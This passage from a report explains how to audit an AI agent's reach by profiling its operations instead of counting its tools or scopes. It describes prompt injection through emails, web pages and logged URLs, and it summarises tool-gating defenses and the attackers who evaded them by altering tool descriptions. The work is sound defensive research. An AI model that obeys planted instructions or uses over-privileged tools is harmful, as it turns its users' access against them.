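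A second version also accounts for how much harm a permission could do. It treats nine permissions that the researchers judged especially risky as if only a third as many apps requested them, which adds about 1.1 to the weight of a rare one. This barely changed how well the score separated 378 known malware samples from ordinary apps, and every version had an AUC above 0.94. The researchers still preferred it to the simplest version because it is harder to game, since malware authors can drop rare permissions they don't need but not the ones their attack depends on.

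Another weakness of plain counts was that the normal number of permissions kept changing. Peng and colleagues found that apps in 2012 requested more permissions on average than apps in 2011, so a fixed cut-off would have flagged more ordinary apps each year. *Android permissions* (2012) proposed comparing an app with others in its category. By that standard, sending texts is normal for a messaging app but suspicious for a wallpaper app. *Generating Summary Risk Scores for Mobile Applications* (2014), by Gates, Li and colleagues, similarly criticized Android's warnings for describing each app's risks without comparing the app with any other.

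These studies tried to predict whether an app was malicious, which is different from how much it could do. A harmless backup app may need access to everything on a phone, while a malicious app may need only to send texts. Permissions also didn't limit all malware, because 36.7% of the samples in Wang and colleagues' collection used exploits to gain full control of the phone. Android was still a good place to test a count, because every app's permissions came from the same list. Even there, which permissions an app had mattered more than how many it had.

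### Four questions to ask before comparing counts

Anyone who wants to use a count to compare the reach of two agents, or of one agent at two dates, can check four things:

1. Do both lists come from the same server or service, with the same settings and credentials?
2. Do both count the same unit, such as tools available after every filter?
3. Are both free of general-purpose tools, and of broad scopes that include many others?
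4. Has the designer kept the same division of functions into tools or scopes?

If the answer to any of these is no, the count can't show which list allows more. If all four answers are yes, the longer list probably allows more, and this conclusion is safest when the longer list contains everything on the shorter one. If the lists have different tools, the longer one could still allow less, as five tools for reading labels allow less than four for sending and deleting mail.

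The Gmail assistant passes all four checks if Google adds a sending tool and changes nothing else. Comparing Google's server with Civic's fails the first check, and comparing Google Calendar's five scopes in 2019 with its 17 in 2025 fails the fourth. Copilot fails the third check both before and after GitHub shortened Copilot's tool list, because it had a terminal in both versions.

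## How to correct a count: a procedure and a worked comparison

When two counts fail any of these checks, an auditor can still compare the agents, but it takes more work. The procedure below replaces each count with a short profile of what the agent can read, what it can change, and which of those changes are irreversible.

1. List the agent's tools and scopes, and record the unit, source and date of each count.
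2. Mark every general-purpose tool, and describe its sandbox, network access and credentials.
3. Expand each scope into the methods it allows and the resources it covers.
4. Merge whatever overlaps, and look for tools that can do more together than apart.
5. Class each remaining item as read, constrained write or write, in a trusted or an untrusted environment.
6. List the irreversible actions.
7. Report a short profile instead of a total.

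### Turning tools and scopes into operations

The inventory should cover every tool available to the agent after all filters are applied, including tools that load on demand. For the Gmail assistant, the inventory would list ten tools from Google's reference for one server and two scopes from the setup guide.

A tool's parameters are a better guide than its name to whether it is general-purpose. A text field that accepts code, a shell command, a database query or the path of a web request is a sign that it is. For each such tool, the auditor records which files it can open, which addresses it can contact and which credentials it can use. The auditor counts a set of browser controls as one general-purpose tool, and likewise a pair of tools that together can edit a script and run it.

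The auditor also has to work out how tools and permissions limit each other. Let T be the operations that the agent's tools can express, and P the operations that its credentials permit. An agent with only narrow tools can do no more than the operations in both sets:

T ∩ P

A code tool that can call an API with the agent's token can send it almost any request. T then includes everything in P, so the agent can do whatever its token permits. For files on the agent's own computer, the operating system's permissions take the place of scopes.

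The Gmail assistant has no general-purpose tool, so it can do only what both its tools and its permissions allow. It can't send mail because it has the permission but no tool, and it can't label messages because it has the tool but no permission. The limit on sending is less secure because the assistant would need only a new tool, whereas labeling would require a new scope that the user would have to approve. The profile should therefore list sending as a dormant permission.

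When a scope is expanded, each recorded item should pair an operation with a resource, such as "read events on the user's own calendars", because the same method can apply to one public calendar or to everyone's private ones. Two tools that perform the same operation on the same mailbox then count as one item, while two copies of a server that connect to different mailboxes are counted separately.

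Merging is also a good time to look for joint effects, because the auditor has all the operations in one list. Checking every pair is slow, so the auditor can start with the most dangerous pairs: an operation that reads private data and one that sends data out, or one that edits a file and one that runs it.

### Read, constrained write and write

The classes in step 5 come from *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2025 after a workshop that it and CAISI held with about 140 experts. Participants suggested seven ways to sort tools, including by function, access, the severity and reversibility of possible harm, and how easily someone can monitor their use. NIST presents two taxonomies that address some of these.

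One taxonomy, the basis of Stein's classification, sorts tools by function into perception, reasoning and action. Its action category ranges from logging in and running code to operating a robotic arm. A sandboxed code interpreter counts as an action tool even if it has no access to files, a network or credentials and so can't affect anything outside its sandbox.

The other taxonomy is more useful for measuring reach, because it sorts by permissions and environment. NIST gives an example for each combination:

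| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Looking up documents in a chosen collection | Using one application's interface or API | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Researching a question on the open web | Browser use | Computer use |

An environment is untrusted if outsiders can put text in front of the agent. An attacker may plant instructions for the model in a web page or an email, which is known as *prompt injection*. This doesn't extend the agent's reach, but it gives outsiders a chance to influence how the agent uses that reach. The Gmail assistant works in an untrusted environment because anyone can send it an email.

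NIST doesn't define exactly where constrained write ends. One workable rule is to call a write constrained if the tool or token limits it to one application or a fixed set of operations. Under this rule, the Gmail assistant's `create_draft` tool is a constrained write. The label doesn't measure how much damage the agent could do within those limits. For example, browser use appears in the constrained column regardless of which accounts the browser is logged in to.

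*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also describes agents by kind of access, covering 30 widely used commercial products without scoring them by number of tools. It reports that 8 of the 13 business workflow agents act by using connectors to customer databases and updating records. Four command-line agents edit files and run terminal commands, and all five browser agents click, type and navigate.

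To qualify for the index, an agent needed write access to a computer and the ability to choose its own tools, among other criteria. An agent with 40 read-only tools would therefore not qualify, while one with only a terminal could. A tool count would also have been hard to define for many of these products, because 20 of the 30 support MCP and the number of tools they have depends partly on which servers each customer connects.

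### Actions that nobody can undo

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a tool destructive if even one call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. By this standard, every shell is destructive, including one in an empty sandbox, so an auditor should apply it only after describing the tool's environment. If a tool can call a whole API, the auditor has to go through the API's methods, because the tool's definition doesn't show which ones are irreversible.

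An action is not necessarily reversible just because it has an opposite method, such as `cancel_booking`. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Because the total is over budget, the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but it can't get a refund for the flight. In another of their examples, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it.

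Trofimov and Novikov also argue that operations don't fall on a single scale from reversible to irreversible. They identify five properties that matter, including whether an agent can safely repeat an operation and whether the order of two operations affects the result. Deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but an agent that retries a payment because it received no confirmation could pay the invoice twice. A single reversibility score would omit these differences, so the profile should name each irreversible action and note any danger in repeating it.

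### Why the result should not be a total

After classing every item, an auditor could give each class a weight and add up the results. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tamimi and Lee, 2018) describes an older software metric that works this way, weighting each method, channel and data item by its potential damage relative to the effort an attacker needs to use it.

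Two research systems from 2026 attach risk to an agent's tools, and one of them computes such a total. In June, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* proposed *risk-aware causal gating*, which decides which tools to show a model at each stage of a task. It gives every tool one of three risk levels:

- Low-risk tools only read, or affect nothing beyond the agent's own working notes.
- Medium-risk tools make changes that are reversible or limited, such as creating a draft.
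- High-risk tools do something irreversible, share something with outsiders or move money.

Medium-risk and high-risk tools also have *authorisation variables*, which are facts that the software must have on record before it shows the model the tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer an email. The software plans a chain of four tools to search, read, draft and send, and shows the model only the next one needed. It hides `send_email` until `recipient_confirmed` is on record. If no trusted tool can supply a missing variable, the software requests outside help and keeps the tool hidden.

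The main test used a simple program that follows any planted instruction if the tool the instruction requires is visible. With all of the roughly 100 tools visible, every attack succeeded. When a filter showed only the tools needed next but ignored risk, 25% of attacks succeeded. With causal gating, which also checks risk, no attacks succeeded and the program still completed every task. Tests with seven language models produced the same attack success rates of 25% and 0%.

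The zero follows almost directly from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the software withholds. The completion rate is more informative, because a stricter system could easily have blocked legitimate work. But the researchers wrote the tasks, the risk labels and the attacks. The protection also depends on who can set the variables. When planted text could set them, 25% of attacks succeeded again. In the benchmark, reading an email is enough to set `recipient_confirmed`, which is a weak form of approval.

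To measure exposure, the researchers counted the visible tools of medium or high risk, then calculated a weighted total with 1 for each medium-risk tool and 4 for each high-risk one. With every tool visible, the count was 26 and the total was 95, which implies 23 high-risk tools and 3 medium-risk ones. The total alone could equally describe an agent with 95 medium-risk tools and no high-risk ones. It also depends heavily on the weight for high-risk tools, since a weight of 3 would give a total of 72 and a weight of 5 would give 118. The researchers argue that the exact weight barely affects which tools their system selects, but it matters a great deal when comparing two totals.

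The other system keeps its measures separate. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) describes software that limits how much risk an agent can accumulate during a task. Before the task starts, a language model extracts any limits in the user's request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum payment. It also picks the category of task, which comes with a list of allowed tools and thresholds based on past runs. There are separate thresholds for all tool calls, for calls that write data or contact outsiders, and for tokens. RATION blocks calls that break a stated limit or use a tool outside the list. If a call would exceed a threshold, RATION holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

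On DTap, the hardest of four security benchmarks, RATION reduced successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. The agent also completed slightly more of its tasks under attack, 69.1% compared with 65.7%. On the other three benchmarks, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Attackers who tailored their text to RATION raised the success rate in DTap's telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, in every case by altering tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy.

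Du and colleagues note that a tool that accepts free-form commands gives a policy less structure to work with. Software can check the amount field of a payment tool against a limit, but in a shell command the amount could be anywhere in a program. Counting calls has the same weakness as counting tools, because a command that deletes 500 files would add one to the number of writing calls, just as a command that deletes one file would.

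### Four agents compared

The four agents below are hypothetical, and the numbers are invented. They all work for a company that has four office services (email, calendar, chat and personnel records) and a web-hosting account. The hosting service's API has 600 methods. Of these, 350 only read data and 250 change something. Of the 250, 60 make changes that can't be undone, such as deleting backups or buying domain names.

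- The **records agent** has 40 narrow tools that read from the office services.
- The **calculation agent** has a Python interpreter with no network, files or credentials.
- The **hosting viewer** uses a server with two tools, like Cloudflare's original design: one searches the API's description and the other runs code that sends requests to the API. Its token permits only reading.
- The **hosting administrator** uses the same server with a full-access token.

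| | Records agent | Calculation agent | Hosting viewer | Hosting administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool count | 40 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Scope count | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| General-purpose tool | None | Interpreter, fully isolated | Code tool that can reach one API | Code tool that can reach one API |
| Can read | 34 operations on office records | Nothing | 350 methods on the hosting account | 350 methods on the hosting account |
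| Can change | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | 250 methods on the hosting account |
| Irreversible actions | None | None | None | 60, including deleting backups |
| Class | Read, untrusted | No access | Read, untrusted | Constrained write, untrusted |

The records agent has 40 tools but only 34 distinct operations, because six of the tools duplicate others. Its eight scopes permit 90 read methods, but it has no tool for 56 of them, so these are dormant permissions. Adding a code tool that could use the agent's token would make all 90 available.

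The calculation agent's interpreter can run programs of any complexity, so the auditor marks it as general-purpose. The auditor then learns from the description of its environment that the programs can't affect anything outside the tool.

The two hosting agents have identical tool definitions and counts, but the administrator can use 250 methods that change the company's hosting and the viewer can use none. An auditor could discover this difference only by expanding the scopes. Both agents work in an untrusted environment, because the hosting service's logs include web addresses that visitors typed, and an attacker could hide instructions in an address.

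Both the tool count and the scope count put the records agent first, although the administrator is the only agent that can change anything. Adding up operations would improve the order, with totals of 34, 0, 350 and 600. But it would make the administrator look less than twice as powerful as the viewer, even though the viewer can't change any settings.

### Comparing profiles by inclusion

Two profiles can be compared without any weights. Let R be an agent's reach, written as a set of operations on particular resources. The second agent can do at least as much as the first if its set includes everything in the first agent's set:

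R₁ ⊆ R₂

MiniScope uses a similar test to place one scope above another, but it compares only methods. Comparing resources as well avoids wrongly ranking access to public events above access to private ones.

Inclusion ranks four of the six possible pairs among the hypothetical agents. The calculation agent ranks below the other three because its set is empty, and the viewer ranks below the administrator. The records agent is unranked against both the viewer and the administrator, because it reads personnel records and they read hosting settings.

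If one agent's set of operations contains the other's, that agent ranks at least as high under any weights that aren't negative. If neither set contains the other, each agent can do something the other can't, and would rank higher if that operation had a large enough weight. The order then depends on what the auditor cares about.

For instance, suppose each read method on the hosting account has a weight of 1 and each operation on office records a weight of p. The viewer's total is 350 and the records agent's is 34p, so the records agent has the higher total once p exceeds about 10.3. A company that worries mainly about leaked personnel files might choose a weight that high. If it reports the weight with the ranking, readers can disagree with the choice.

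An auditor can also rank two agents without weights by asking a narrower question, such as which has more write power. The records agent has no write methods, and the administrator has 250. The administrator has more write power than any of the other agents.

### How much raters disagree

Counting 40 tools takes a few minutes, but profiling them takes much longer, and two auditors may class the same tool differently. Several teams have measured how often raters agree. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three people label tools by the actions they allow, such as sending, spending or deleting. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's draft labels with an independent rater's. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for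 Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) graded tools on five levels of risk and had a researcher grade a sample without seeing the original labels. Yao and colleagues used two language models as raters.

| Study | Labels | Tools compared | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Kinds of action | 120 | Not given | 0.88 |
| Yao and colleagues | Destructive or not | 366 | 89% | 0.70 |
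| Parkinson and colleagues | Read, write or administer | 150 | 82% | 0.70 |
| Li and colleagues | Five levels of risk | 150 | 60% | 0.36 |

The last column combines different statistics, so small differences in it mean little. The large gap between the first and last rows suggests that people agree more readily on what a tool does than on how dangerous it is. This favours a profile with a few classes and a list of named actions over a fine-grained risk scale.

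Disagreements also tend to involve the same classes. In the sample that Parkinson and colleagues checked, 20 of the 27 disputes were over tools originally labeled "write" that the rater labeled "administer". Using a single class for both would avoid those disputes, but it would group minor edits with sweeping ones. When raters in the causal gating study disagreed, the researchers took the higher risk level. This is sensible for safety, because rating a tool too high only adds a check, while rating it too low can expose a dangerous tool.

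Step 2 looks more worrying because raters in Stein's survey agreed far less on whether a server was general-purpose than on what its tools did. But the procedure also relies on facts an auditor can test, such as whether code can open a file, contact an address or use a password.

A plain count avoids these disputes only by giving every tool the same weight, which is also a judgement.

### What a program can do

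A program can fetch the tool list and read the scopes from an authorisation record without any judgement. Where a service publishes machine-readable descriptions of its API, as Google does, a program can also expand the scopes into methods and merge duplicates. A person may still need to work out which resources each scope covers. A script that runs inside a sandbox can try to open files, contact an outside address and find credentials. If an attempt succeeds, the sandbox allows that action, but a failure doesn't prove that there is no other way out.

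Classifying the tools can be only partly automated. Yan tested a language model on 100 tools that had not been used to write its instructions. It identified the main action for 90% of them, but gave exactly the right set of labels for only 69%. When Yan simulated rules that blocked one kind of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Over ten repeated runs, the action labels changed for five of ten ambiguous tools, but for none of ten clear ones. An auditor could therefore run the model several times and have a person check any tool whose labels change, though this would still miss errors the model makes consistently.

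Broad labels based on permissions matched the human labels much less often than the language model's labels did. The permission-based method assigned each tool to a read, write or admin scope, then assumed the tool could perform every action in that scope. It matched the human labels exactly for 16.7% of the 120 tools. The language model matched them for 72.5%, although the 120 tools included 20 that Yan had used to refine its instructions.

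Irreversible actions are the hardest to find automatically. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that looked for telltale verbs, annotations and descriptions. When they listed every tool in 40 repositories, they found the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. Two language models that could read the source code did much better on the tools they examined. Two human annotators were sure about the status of 56 sampled tools, and they agreed with the models' final labels on 51 of them. In the other five, the models had labelled an action destructive that the annotators judged reversible or harmless.

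Developers' own annotations aren't enough to correct a count. Afsar found that 72 servers annotated all of their tools and 122 annotated none, so an auditor will often have no annotations to start from. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and concluded that the standard annotations give only coarse hints about what a call does. Yao and colleagues found destructive tools annotated as read-only or non-destructive. The MCP specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

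Imperfect labels can still be useful. Parkinson and colleagues had a language model label 3,264 tools in a single pass, then showed the labels to agents choosing between tools of different power. The less powerful tools were enough for every task. The labels reduced premature use of the more powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not. When also instructed to use the least powerful tool, the best-performing model completed 51.1% of tasks without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

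The amount of human work also depends on the agent. For the calculation agent, the auditor only has to confirm that the interpreter is isolated. For the records agent and the hosting viewer, the auditor must check that their scopes are read-only and decide how sensitive the data is. Only the hosting administrator requires someone to go through 250 methods and decide which changes the company could not undo.
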